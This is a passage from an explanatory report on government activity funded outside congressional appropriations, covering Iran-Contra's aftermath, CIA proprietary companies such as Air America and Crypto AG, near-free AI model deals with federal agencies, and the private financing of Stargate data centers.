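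A jury convicted North of altering and destroying documents, accepting an illegal gratuity, and aiding the obstruction of Congress. Another jury convicted Poindexter of conspiracy, false statements, and obstruction. Appeals courts reversed both men's convictions. Secord pleaded guilty to making false statements to Congress, and Hakim to supplementing North's salary. Because the main charge never reached a jury, no court decided whether the Boland Amendment covered the NSC, or whether officials may run a war on donated money.

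### What Congress changed

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed prohibiting officials from asking outsiders to pay for activities that Congress had barred the government from funding. Congress included a version of his proposal in a 1989 State Department authorization bill, which President George H. W. Bush vetoed that November. Bush argued, much as the minority had in 1987, that the restriction would interfere with the president's conduct of diplomacy.

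In August 1991, Congress replaced the law on presidential findings, the formal approvals for covert action. The old statute had required a finding only for operations by the CIA. Reagan's own orders extended the requirement to other agencies, but he had signed no finding for North's operation. The new law, now at 50 U.S.C. § 3093, requires a written finding for a covert action by any part of the government. Each finding must specify whether the president expects an outside party to help fund the operation or take a significant part in it. A finding cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute.

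If the Saudi payments were funding a covert action by Reagan's staff, these rules would have required him to record them in writing, and the intelligence committees should then have learned of them. But the law does not require Congress to vote on the outside money, and it sets no limit on the amount. It also depends on officials admitting that a covert action exists, and North and his superiors denied theirs for two years.

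## CIA companies that earned their own money

The Enterprise was a private imitation of the CIA's proprietary companies, businesses the agency had secretly owned since 1950. There were many, including airlines, insurers, a travel service and a security firm. Some had paying customers, and the CIA let them keep and spend what they earned.

The fullest account comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the US intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Among other concerns, it examined whether company profits gave the CIA a "back door" to money Congress had not approved. It concluded that they no longer did, but its own evidence suggests that they sometimes had.

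### Why an intelligence agency buys a business

The CIA usually owned companies to provide cover. An intelligence officer abroad needs a plausible job, and a small import-export firm with $25,000 or less in capital could provide one. A declassified draft of the Church Committee (1976) chapter on these companies mentions a travel service in Southeast Asia that the CIA set up in 1973, for $5,900, as cover for an agent working against the local Communist Party. The draft counts 71 companies that did real business in July 1974. Another 215 or so were "notional", consisting of little more than a name, a bank account and someone to answer the telephone.

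The CIA also bought companies for the work they could do. Its own airline could fly weapons at shorter notice than a hired one, and more secretly, because the crews did not have to explain the cargo to outside owners.

Officially, the CIA did not run its companies to make money, and the officer in charge of them told the Committee, "I am not in the business to make money." But commercial income did pay some costs, and it made the companies' cover more convincing. One CIA security firm guarded buildings, carried out background checks, and helped the agency watch dissident groups in Washington. It never made a true profit, but its books showed a small one, on which it paid taxes, so that competitors would not become suspicious.

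### Permission to spend and permission to keep

The CIA Act of 1949 lets the agency spend its money "without regard to the provisions of law and regulations" that govern other federal spending. For confidential spending, the director's signature is the only accounting required. The CIA relied on this law to buy and run companies. In 1974 a federal court in Florida dismissed a challenge to how the agency had sold one of them.

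Whether a company could keep its earnings was a harder question, because the Miscellaneous Receipts Act generally sends the government's income to the Treasury. In January 1958 the CIA's general counsel ruled that the companies could use their income, including profits, for "proper corporate or company purposes." The CIA saw no reason to treat its companies more strictly than openly government-owned corporations, some of which Congress allows to pay for their activities from their own income. On this view, a company that spent its earnings on its own business was not augmenting the agency's appropriation.

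One important weakness of the comparison is that Congress creates ordinary government corporations by law and can examine their budgets, but it had not created the CIA's companies and did not know about many of them. The legal advice also wasn't independent, because Lawrence Houston, the CIA's longtime general counsel, helped set up the agency's first companies. His office later supervised the insurance business, one of only two that made significant profits.

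### Air America's customers

In 1949 the American general Claire Chennault and his partner, Whiting Willauer, were running an airline in China, Civil Air Transport, while the Communists were winning the civil war. The CIA paid them about $750,000 in advance for flying time and had used all of it by January 1950. When the owners ran short of money again that summer, the agency bought the airline because it wanted secure transport in Asia and hoped to keep the planes out of Communist hands. The State Department agreed on condition that the CIA would sell the business as soon as it could, but the CIA kept it for about 25 years.

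The airline became Air America, which a 1989 CIA memo describes as the largest of the agency's proprietary companies. At its peak, it and its sister companies had more than 8,000 employees. The airline lost money at first, and the CIA subsidized it by up to $1.2 million a year. The open subsidy ended around 1958, when the business became profitable.

Most of its customers were parts of the US government. It repaired aircraft for the Air Force on Taiwan, flew military cargo, and carried rice in Laos for the US foreign aid agency. It also sold passenger tickets between Hong Kong, Taipei and Tokyo. In 1959 the head of Northwest Orient Airlines complained to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, that the government was taking his passengers. The board sided with the CIA, and one member told the Northwest head that a private competitor would have given him more trouble.

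The CIA helped arrange the government business. In the mid-1950s it asked the Air Force to consider its interests when awarding contracts, because enough outside work would keep large aircraft available without a subsidy. For quiet periods, the agency set up what looked like a military unit on Okinawa, which paid Air America to keep planes on standby. In 1960 the military began requiring its air contractors to hold a license that Air America could not get, so the CIA bought Southern Air Transport, a small Miami airline that already had one, for $307,506.10.

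Much of Air America's revenue was therefore money that Congress had appropriated to other agencies for other purposes. Members who voted for aid to Laos were also helping to support a CIA airline, much as the Bundestag unknowingly voted for the loans to Israel. The aid agency got the rice deliveries it paid for, but Congress had not knowingly approved the airline's profit on the work or the spare flying capacity that the work supported.

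Air America earned more than 40 percent on its Air Force maintenance contracts, enough to interest the Renegotiation Board, a federal body that recovered excessive profits from contractors. In the early 1960s the CIA got Air America an exemption, partly because it feared that the board's staff would discover who owned the company. The CIA then voluntarily repaid some of the profit to the Air Force. But in April 1974 the board told Air America that $14.4 million in profits from 1967 to 1973 was subject to renegotiation, according to a CIA memo whose writer could not guess how much the company might have to return.

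An audit did not necessarily reveal that the CIA owned a company. In the 1950s the CIA tested Air America's security by letting the tax authorities audit it without telling the auditors who owned it. Afterward the CIA asked one of them who he thought the owner was. He said he had considered a Russian operation, "but I came to the conclusion that it was Rockefeller money."

Critics also accused Air America of earning money from drugs. The Committee found no evidence of this. It relied heavily on a 1972 inquiry by the CIA's own inspector general, who acknowledged that opium had sometimes been aboard the planes but blamed passengers and ground staff. The historian Alfred McCoy has argued that the CIA gave transport and protection to allies in the drug trade, which is different from claiming that the agency paid for operations with drug profits.

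### Selling the airlines

In April 1972 the CIA's director decided to sell or close the airlines, but to keep Air America until the war in Southeast Asia ended. The agency sold Southern Air Transport first, to the man who had owned it before 1960 and had been its nominal president since. He paid $2.1 million for the shares and $3.1 million to settle a debt to Air America, another CIA company.

A competing airline had offered about $2 million more. The CIA refused, partly because public hearings would have followed and partly because the bidder had written to the CIA itself, so accepting would have confirmed that the agency owned the airline, which was still officially a secret. The agency could defend its price as slightly above an independent valuation of $2.1 million for the business as a going concern, but the Church Committee conceded in its draft that open bidding might have raised as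 much or more.

The buyer then used an option to purchase an aircraft from Air America for $3.15 million and immediately resold it for $4.35 million. The sale agreement barred such windfalls, and an arbitrator awarded the $1.2 million difference to the CIA's side. That brought the agency's total to $6.47 million.

The secrecy did not last. Competing airlines complained to members of Congress and to GAO, and in March 1974 the company's employees sued, claiming among other things that they were entitled to CIA pensions. In its defense, the CIA admitted that it had owned the airline. Unpaid creditors later threatened likewise to expose the Iran affair.

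The CIA found few buyers for Air America. It sold its Taiwan maintenance business in January 1975 and disposed of most of the rest piece by piece, returning between $20 million and $25 million to the Treasury. MuckRock's *What happens when the CIA shuts down a front organization?* describes a closure in which GAO, the White House budget office and the chairmen of two congressional committees approved the sale of assets, and an accounting firm audited the final payments. It adds that in many other cases, closing a company meant finding a new way to pay for the same work.

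### An insurer with a stock portfolio

The CIA's insurance business grew out of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Four American airmen died there, and the agency had to improvise payments to their families that nobody could trace to the government. Houston wanted something more reliable. In 1962 the CIA put $4 million into a group of insurance companies, most of them abroad. They paid pensions and death benefits to foreign agents, held money that agents could not safely spend, and insured risks that ordinary insurers would not accept.

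An insurer collects money before it pays claims and invests it in the meantime. Houston feared that holding only US government bonds, the safest choice, would be "a dead giveaway," so the companies bought what a private insurer might buy. The draft lists $20.8 million in Eurobonds (bonds sold outside the issuer's home market), $7 million in bank deposits abroad, and common stock that had cost $2.4 million. In 1974 the companies took in $4.1 million, spent $2.5 million and kept the difference.

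The Church Committee's published chapter says that stock sales had earned the CIA more than $500,000 over twelve years. That figure is correct, but it leaves out losses on shares the companies had not sold. According to a table in the committee's draft, the stock they still held in 1974 had fallen in value from $2.4 million to about $700,000, a paper loss three times as large as all their gains from selling stock.

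By 1970 the business had about $30 million in assets, and the CIA's inspector general found that Congress had apparently never heard how large it was. The CIA also did not give it an annual budget or operational review, because it no longer counted as a "project" under the agency's rules. Houston replied that his office and senior managers had received detailed monthly reports. He said of Congress, "there was not deliberate avoidance; we just didn't get to it."

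Owning shares created another problem, since the CIA also bought goods from American companies and collected secret economic information. An official could have bought stock in a company that was about to win a CIA contract. Houston said he had checked the portfolio against the agency's contracts and refused some purchases. The Committee found no sign that the insurer had tried to move markets, and thought the insurer's funds were too small to do so. New CIA rules nevertheless barred the insurer from buying more American stock and required it to sell what it had.

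### Spending the same money again

The insurance business and the airlines worked much like a revolving fund. Suppose Congress votes $10 million for an airline that exactly covers its costs. The airline spends the money in its first year, earns it back from customers and spends it again. After five years it has spent $50 million, but the agency has had to ask Congress for money only once.

Congress creates many such funds, and federal budget rules require agencies to submit accounts for them. The CIA submitted only what Congress and the White House budget office specifically requested, so its companies had what the Church Committee called "near invisibility" in the budget. A new company that needed little money did not appear there at all. When a company needed more, the CIA could draw on its Contingency Reserve, a fund for unplanned operations, and Congress found out afterward.

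Companies also returned money to the CIA when they closed or had cash to spare. Until 1975, the agency treated this money as a refund of its earlier spending, and only the excess over that spending had to go to the Treasury. The agency sometimes put companies' net proceeds into the Contingency Reserve and later released them for operations. This let the CIA fund operations outside the budget Congress approved, as critics had suspected, although the sums were probably small, since few of the companies made much profit.

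In February 1975 the CIA's general counsel ruled that all money the companies returned must go to the Treasury. One sentence in the Committee's chapter gives the opposite account, but it appears to be a mistake, because two other passages and the draft agree that the money had to go to the Treasury. The ruling still let a company keep whatever it needed for its own business, and the CIA largely decided how much that was, with no outside auditor checking its judgment.

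The Committee was willing to let the companies continue. It recommended that the CIA report their activities and the results of its audits to a new oversight committee, and it favored including full accounts of them in the agency's budget. It also admitted that no rule could entirely prevent a president or CIA director from ordering a small, risky operation and paying for it with company profits. Ten years later, North did something similar with the markup on missiles. But private citizens owned the Enterprise, so rules for CIA-owned companies might not have covered it.

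### How much the companies earned

The sixteen biggest companies made a total profit of $50 million between 1947 and 1975, or less than $2 million a year. The CIA's Office of Security alone spent about $19 million in fiscal year 1974. The sixteen companies together lost money in 1971, 1973 and 1975, and most of the companies that did real business needed support from the agency's budget. Their start-up money also came from that budget, so Congress had initially funded them, even if it did not know what the money was for.

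The CIA gained more than these profits. Its companies had a gross income of about $1.6 billion, nearly half of it from outside the agency. That money paid for aircraft, crews and workshops that the CIA could use when it needed them. Without other customers, the agency would have had to ask Congress for a larger budget or make do with a smaller airline, so an airline could weaken Congress's control without making a profit.

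The need for secrecy limited the companies' growth. A firm small enough to hide easily could not support a war, and people would wonder who was paying for a large airline in remote parts of Laos. The Committee concluded that the operation there "simply could not be concealed in the end." Houston doubted that the CIA could ever hide a big airline again and thought the agency should use proprietary companies only as a last resort.

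### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, avoided some of these limits. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, made an informal agreement with the American codebreaker William Friedman in the early 1950s. According to the National Security Archive, a research organization in Washington, the agreement let US intelligence decide which countries received machines whose codes it could break. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company for $5.75 million. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, reports that each owned half until 1994, when the CIA became the sole owner.

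The CIA and the BND used Crypto AG mainly to read other governments' messages. The Washington Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries for decades* (2020) describes how customers paid for equipment that exposed their secrets. The Daily Herald, which carried the same story, reports that at times in the 1980s Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers read. The company also made millions of dollars in profits, which the two agencies split and spent on other operations.

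Crypto AG is a clearer example of off-budget funding than Air America. The airline earned much of its money from US agencies, whereas Crypto AG sold to foreign governments and its profits did not stay in the business. The evidence for the profits is fairly good, because the reporters had both a CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officials. Those officials complained about the Americans on other points but agreed that the operation had been a great success. But both accounts come from the agencies themselves, and "millions" does not show how much any operation received.

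The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the CIA's 1975 rule that money returned by its companies belonged in the Treasury. The agency could perhaps have argued that the rule did not apply to Crypto AG, which it only half owned. The company may also be missing from the Church Committee's figures, because the Committee defined a proprietary company as one that the CIA owned outright.

Crypto AG's ownership remained officially secret for almost fifty years. Journalists from the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television revealed it in February 2020, as DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the operation and benefited from it.

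## AI services sold to US agencies for a dollar or less

In August and September 2025, four AI companies began offering their models to US agencies for a dollar or less. Private investors were in effect subsidizing the government's work, and a new technology spread through federal offices before Congress had to vote any significant money for it. The CIA's companies brought in money from outside the budget, and an agency gets a similar benefit when a supplier charges it almost nothing, because it can ask Congress for less. However, these were not state-directed programs, because the agencies did not control how the companies built the models.

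### The 2025 offers

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through. Its OneGov program, launched in April 2025, seeks lower prices by treating the whole government as one customer. GSA (2025) announced on August 6 that any participating federal agency, regardless of its size, could use ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for $1 for a year. The government had previously contracted to pay $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Three other companies made similar deals within two months.

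| Company and product | Price per agency | Announced | First term | Terms on November 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | August 6, 2025 | One year | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 | August 12, 2025 | Up to one year | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 | August 21, 2025 | Through 2026 | $0.47 until February 2027 |
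| xAI, Grok | $0.42 | September 25, 2025 | 18 months | $0.42 until March 2027 |

The last column comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, an online price list. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

Along with their software, Anthropic promised technical support and xAI promised engineers to help agencies use Grok. GSA also described an "upgrade path" from xAI's cheap version to subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits.

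Anthropic's offer was the only one of the four that GSA announced for all three branches of government. GSA said that members of Congress and the courts could pay the same $1 if they approved the arrangement, but would have to buy through their own contracts. OpenAI's first offer covered only the executive branch, according to *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025).

### What happened when the first terms ended

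FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reports that Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's office for technology products, said in August 2026 that prices would "eventually increase". OpenAI's prices were the first to rise. Since October 1, agencies have paid OpenAI half its standard rate for each token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI also waived a fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

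Anthropic's $1 offer remained in place through a dispute with the Pentagon, during which President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using the company's products. GSA moved to take Claude off its central AI platform, then reversed course after a court order. Carahsoft, which resells Claude to the government, had advertised the $1 price only until August 10, 2026, but it lasted until October 31. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* describes the usage-based agreement that GSA announced on October 27. That article and other reports from 2026 list the old price as $1 per user, whereas GSA's 2025 announcement lists it as $1 per agency. A department with 100,000 users would pay $100,000 under the first price and $1 under the second, but either sum would be a tiny part of its budget.

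Google kept its price at 47 cents and repeatedly moved the end date, and xAI's first term has not yet ended. GSA's own AI platform, USAi, was free to agencies until September 2026, when GSA began charging them for it, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

### Why a near-zero price weakens Congress's control

Smeltzer said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access. If each order covered one agency at a dollar or less, the government paid little more than $120 in total. At the earlier price of $191 per user, ChatGPT alone would have cost about $650 million a year for that many people. Agencies would probably have bought far fewer licenses at that price, but they would have had to pay for them from their budgets.

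Congress examines agencies largely through their requests for money. A software purchase seldom has its own heading in a spending bill, but a large one increases the agency's request, and committee staff can ask what the software is for. Buying a chatbot for $1 leaves the request unchanged, so no official has to explain to a subcommittee what the chatbot will do or what it will cost in two years. Congress can still hold hearings or pass a rider, but it has to raise the matter itself, and the service continues if it does nothing.

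GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.6 billion. If that figure compares the OneGov prices with normal ones, it is also a rough estimate of the value of services that agencies received without asking Congress to pay for them. The companies probably spent much less, since an unused account costs little to provide.

An agency gets its first substantial bill for the tools after employees have built them into their work. A committee then has to take away something the agency already uses if it refuses the money, which is harder than declining to start. Donations for Dimona and the White House ballroom similarly postponed the argument over public money, though on a different scale.

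### Why a $1 contract is probably not augmentation

An agency that uses outside money to enlarge its program usually violates the rule against augmentation. GAO has been more lenient about outside services. In GAO's *General Services Administration*, GSA planned to hire real estate brokers who would charge it nothing and earn their money from commissions. GAO found no augmentation because GSA would receive services, not money. It drew on an earlier case in which trade-show promoters had given the Federal Communications Commission free exhibition space, which let the Commission tell more people about radio technology without spending more.

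In both cases GAO accepted that outside help could expand what an agency did. That is hard to reconcile with its reasoning in the Postal Service case, but the decisions do not directly conflict because the inspector general in that case wanted money. The distinction between money and services ignores how much the help is worth, so it might allow a company to sell an agency $100 million of computing time for a dollar.

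The ban on voluntary services raises a separate problem. GAO's *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007) considered a company that offered to organize agencies' conferences for free and recover its costs from exhibitors, sponsors and attendees. GAO concluded that agencies could accept because the contract was binding, the agency would owe nothing, and the company had no expectation of payment from the government.

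A $1 contract is slightly more secure legally than a free one. Contracts generally require consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for what it gets, and a gift has none. Courts do not usually ask whether the price was fair, so a dollar can be enough. An agency that pays OpenAI $1 is a customer, and the company must provide the service for the agreed term and cannot later bill for the normal price. Similarly, xAI's engineers are not volunteers if their help is part of what the agency bought.

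Under GAO's reasoning even a free service can be lawful, so calling the dollar a formality and the arrangement a gift would not by itself make it unlawful. A better objection is that the conference organizer earned its money from exhibitors, whereas the AI companies hope to earn theirs from the same agencies in later years. That hope gives them no legal claim, but the ban on voluntary services is supposed to protect Congress from pressure to pay for help it never approved. An agency that has come to depend on cheap AI can create much the same pressure.

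GAO has also left open some questions about no-cost contracts, including whether an agency can use one for work central to its mission. In answers to agencies' questions, which GSA's *No-cost contracting guidance for conference, meeting, event and trade show planning services* repeats, GAO said it had not specifically examined this. A chatbot that helps decide who receives a disability benefit would be much closer to such work than one that tidies up emails.

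### The protest that GAO dismissed

GAO also hears companies' complaints about federal contracts. On August 15, 2025, Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells AI tools to the government, protested the OpenAI and Anthropic offers. It argued that unlimited licenses for $1 did not reflect normal commercial practice, would lock agencies in and would hurt later competition. It also claimed that ChatGPT did not meet federal security requirements. The objections GAO described did not include augmentation.

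GAO dismissed the case against OpenAI's offer that December without deciding whether any of this was true. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that Carahsoft already had a contract that included ChatGPT, and that GSA had changed that contract's price list rather than awarding a new one. GAO does not normally review changes to existing contracts. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond a contract's original scope, but only for a company that bid, or might have bid, for the contract. Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier with no right to object. GAO dismissed the complaint about Claude on the same grounds in a parallel decision.

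Ask Sage was competing with the $1 products under the same reseller's contract and still could not get a ruling, and a taxpayer would have even less chance of getting one. GAO could consider augmentation separately if an agency or a member of Congress asked for its opinion.

### Savings and dependence

GSA's best argument is that agencies should try a new technology before committing to it. A cheap trial can spare taxpayers a bad long-term contract, and Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted the chance to try the technology first. A NASA procurement official said OneGov had helped his agency "really prove value". Central bargaining also has advantages that have little to do with AI. Agencies had often paid different prices for the same software, and FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* quotes a health official who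 preferred one negotiation to fifty.

Actual use of the tools is harder to determine. GSA says its AI agreements expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, described that figure as the number of people who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI counts just over 1 million users, including those in state and local government. Anthropic reports that weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October 2026, but without a starting number, it is unclear how many users that added.

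Critics think the low prices were meant to make agencies dependent on the sellers. Garland (2026), in *The coming AI reckoning*, compares this dependence with the government's reliance on Microsoft. The Department of Veterans Affairs signed a Microsoft contract in April 2025 worth $930 million a year. Garland, a procurement lawyer whose clients include technology companies, says the AI offers generally left out the interfaces an agency needs to connect its own software to several companies' models. An agency could own all its data and still be unable to switch companies, because a model tuned on one company's platform will not run on another's.

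The Microsoft comparison is loose, since that contract followed some thirty years of use and covered far more than one product. The renewals also answer part of Garland's criticism. Anthropic's new discount covers its programming interface, and agencies can still choose among several suppliers. But OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their nominal prices with real ones after little more than a year. In an early sign of dependence, the Department of Health and Human Services intends to award a contract for Claude without competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026), which attributes the news to the trade publication Nextgov. The department may have good reasons to prefer Claude, so this does not prove that it was locked in.

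Agencies that pay usage charges again risk violating the Antideficiency Act by committing more money than they have. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cites analysts who say that token costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can run up much of the bill. GSA advises agencies to set limits on use.

Critics also worry about influence and access to data. Engineers who work inside an agency learn what it needs, and their employer can use that knowledge to win the next contract. An xAI founder said the company wanted to "deeply understand the needs of our government", which could lead to better service, a sales advantage, or both. Garland reports that GSA proposed a contract clause in 2026 on data ownership, handling and disclosure. OpenAI's renewal includes GSA's terms for protecting government data. These protections came after agencies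 had used the tools for months, although the original contracts may also have had protections.

### The Pentagon's contracts

In July 2025, just before the first $1 offer, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to the same four companies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies* lists them. The Pentagon pays for such work from its appropriations, so appropriators could examine the contracts, worth up to $800 million in total, and could cut the office's budget or attach a rider to it.

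But an appropriation did not give Congress control over the terms. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same month. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and that a federal appeals court upheld the label in September. Officials and executives were deciding how the military could use AI, and Congress would have had to pass a law or a rider to decide this itself.

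Most legislators cannot see the details of how the military uses these models on classified networks, which makes supervision harder. But if the Pentagon pays for that work with appropriated money, some members of Congress will still have a vote on it. Representative Engel's leverage over the Manhattan Project came from such a vote. If the Army had been buying the project's services for a dollar, he could have threatened only the rest of the Army's budget.

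## Stargate, the private AI project announced from the White House

The investors who in effect subsidized federal agencies' use of ChatGPT were also paying for the data centers behind it. The most ambitious of these are part of a project called Stargate. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, and said that private companies would spend $500 billion on it. Congress did not vote on the plan, and no law required the companies to seek its approval.

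### What the companies and the president promised

Three executives joined Trump: Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) described Stargate as a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least."

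The companies worded the plan more carefully. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank, the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund covered in a later section. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. The statement did not disclose each shareholder's contribution or how much the company would borrow.

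Trump offered help but no federal money. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, and he promised to make it easy for the companies to generate their own electricity at the sites.

Ellison said the project would be impossible without Trump, and Son said the partners would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost the election. But Ellison also said ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas, so the work had started under the previous president.

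The $500 billion was a loose figure. Son said he had promised Trump $100 billion in December, Trump had told him to "go for $200," and he had come back with $500 billion. But Trump told the same audience that the $500 billion came on top of Son's earlier pledge. Son also called the total a "goal," which seems accurate, since the sum had grown fivefold in a month.

### A joint venture with no staff

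More than a year later, the joint venture had hired nobody and was not developing any data centers, according to three people involved. The technology news site The Information reported their account in February 2026, and The Decoder relayed it in *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what and how to structure the venture. All three companies declined to comment, so the account rests on anonymous sources, but it fits the contracts that followed.

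Those contracts did not depend on the joint venture. In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced a deal for 4.5 gigawatts of data centers at several US sites. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In January 2026 OpenAI signed a lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that had until recently built solar farms. A third developer, Vantage Data Centers, is building a campus called Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas.

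"Stargate" has therefore become a label for separate deals with different owners, most of which have OpenAI as the main user. SB Energy (2026) still described OpenAI and SoftBank's investment in the company as building on "the $500 billion Stargate commitment" announced from the White House. No single company has a budget for the full $500 billion that a congressional committee could ask to see.

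### Who owns and pays for two Texas sites

OpenAI gets its computing power at Abilene through several other companies. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the campus on a site developed by the energy company Lancium. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the buildings through a joint venture, which by May 2025 had raised about $15 billion in debt and equity. JPMorgan supplied most of the loans. Oracle rents the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI. The Financial Times put the cost of the chips at about $40 billion. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was trained there, and that Oracle called the campus nearly complete in November 2026.

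OpenAI and SoftBank disagreed over who would own the Milam County site. Under the compromise that The Decoder describes, SB Energy develops and owns the project, while OpenAI controls the design and rents directly from SB Energy on a long-term lease.

| | Abilene | Milam County |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the buildings | Joint venture of Crusoe and Blue Owl | Milam County Data Center LLC, for SB Energy |
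| Main borrowers | The joint venture for the buildings, Oracle for its own expansion | SB Energy |
| Tenant | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Who supplies the chips | Oracle | The tenant |
| Who bears overruns | Unclear; Oracle and OpenAI reportedly share them at their later sites | Probably SB Energy, as owner and developer |

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists a first building in Milam County of 548,950 square feet, with four data halls, at an estimated cost of $470 million excluding chips. The entry describes the project as "privately funded, on private land for private use," and records that the tenant is not providing the money.

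The last point is true only in a narrow sense. OpenAI was not paying the builders, but it had helped finance its landlord, SB Energy. Three months before the registration, OpenAI and SoftBank had each invested $500 million in the company. The investment firm Ares had put in $800 million the year before.

SB Energy, the landlord, also granted OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares later on agreed terms. They were worth an estimated $3.6 billion in January 2026 and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal story based on draft filings. W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that the warrants helped secure OpenAI as the main tenant in Milam County, and that SB Energy will account for them as a discount on the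 rent. OpenAI's real rent therefore depends partly on the value of SB Energy's shares.

The register listed October 15, 2026, as the first building's completion date. SB Energy still had no data center in operation when it updated its stock market filing on November 19, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary. It expected to collect its first rent before the end of the year. The company as a whole owed $4.6 billion at the end of September.

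### The lenders' doubts and the federal guarantee

OpenAI had first tried to build its own data centers. The Decoder reports that lenders refused to finance them because OpenAI was losing a lot of money and had not proved that its business could work. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank, which could borrow more easily or already had the backing of other investors.

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted help from banks, private equity and perhaps governments. She spoke of a "backstop," a guarantee that would allow the financing to happen. Lenders charge less interest and lend more when a government promises to repay a loan if the borrower fails.

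Her remark caused a row, and she withdrew it within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had confused her point. The next day David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other companies would replace any that failed. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories.

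Sacks ruled out a bailout, a rescue after a failure, whereas Friar had described a guarantee given beforehand. His social media post also did not bind the government. But it left OpenAI with no obvious prospect of federal support for its data centers.

A federal guarantee would have needed Congress's approval. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, an agency must estimate a loan guarantee's lifetime cost to the government, after fees, and Congress generally has to provide that amount in advance. If an agency guaranteed $100 billion of data center debt and expected to lose 8 percent of it, it would need $8 billion in budget authority before signing, even if no cash left the Treasury for years. Signing without that authority would also violate the Antideficiency Act.

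Some federal credit programs let the borrower pay the government's expected cost, so Congress doesn't have to appropriate new money for it. But Congress created those programs, decided who could apply and usually limits how much they can guarantee. To use one, OpenAI would have had to meet the existing rules or ask Congress for new ones, whereas a bank can lend to a data center developer without a vote in Congress.

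### Nvidia's guarantee instead

Nine months after Friar's remark, a private company, Nvidia, offered much the same kind of support. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a data center campus that SB Energy plans to build in southern Ohio. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Nvidia's agreement to protect the landlord. If OpenAI abandons the lease, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell the site for too little, Nvidia will reportedly pay the difference, up to $105 billion.

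Nvidia has a commercial reason to take this risk, because the campus is expected to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips. SB Energy needs the guarantee to borrow on good terms. Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO* quotes SB Energy's chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, as saying that Nvidia's part "helps us to unlock things like investment-grade financing." The draft filings warn that financing the Ohio campus depends significantly on the guarantee.

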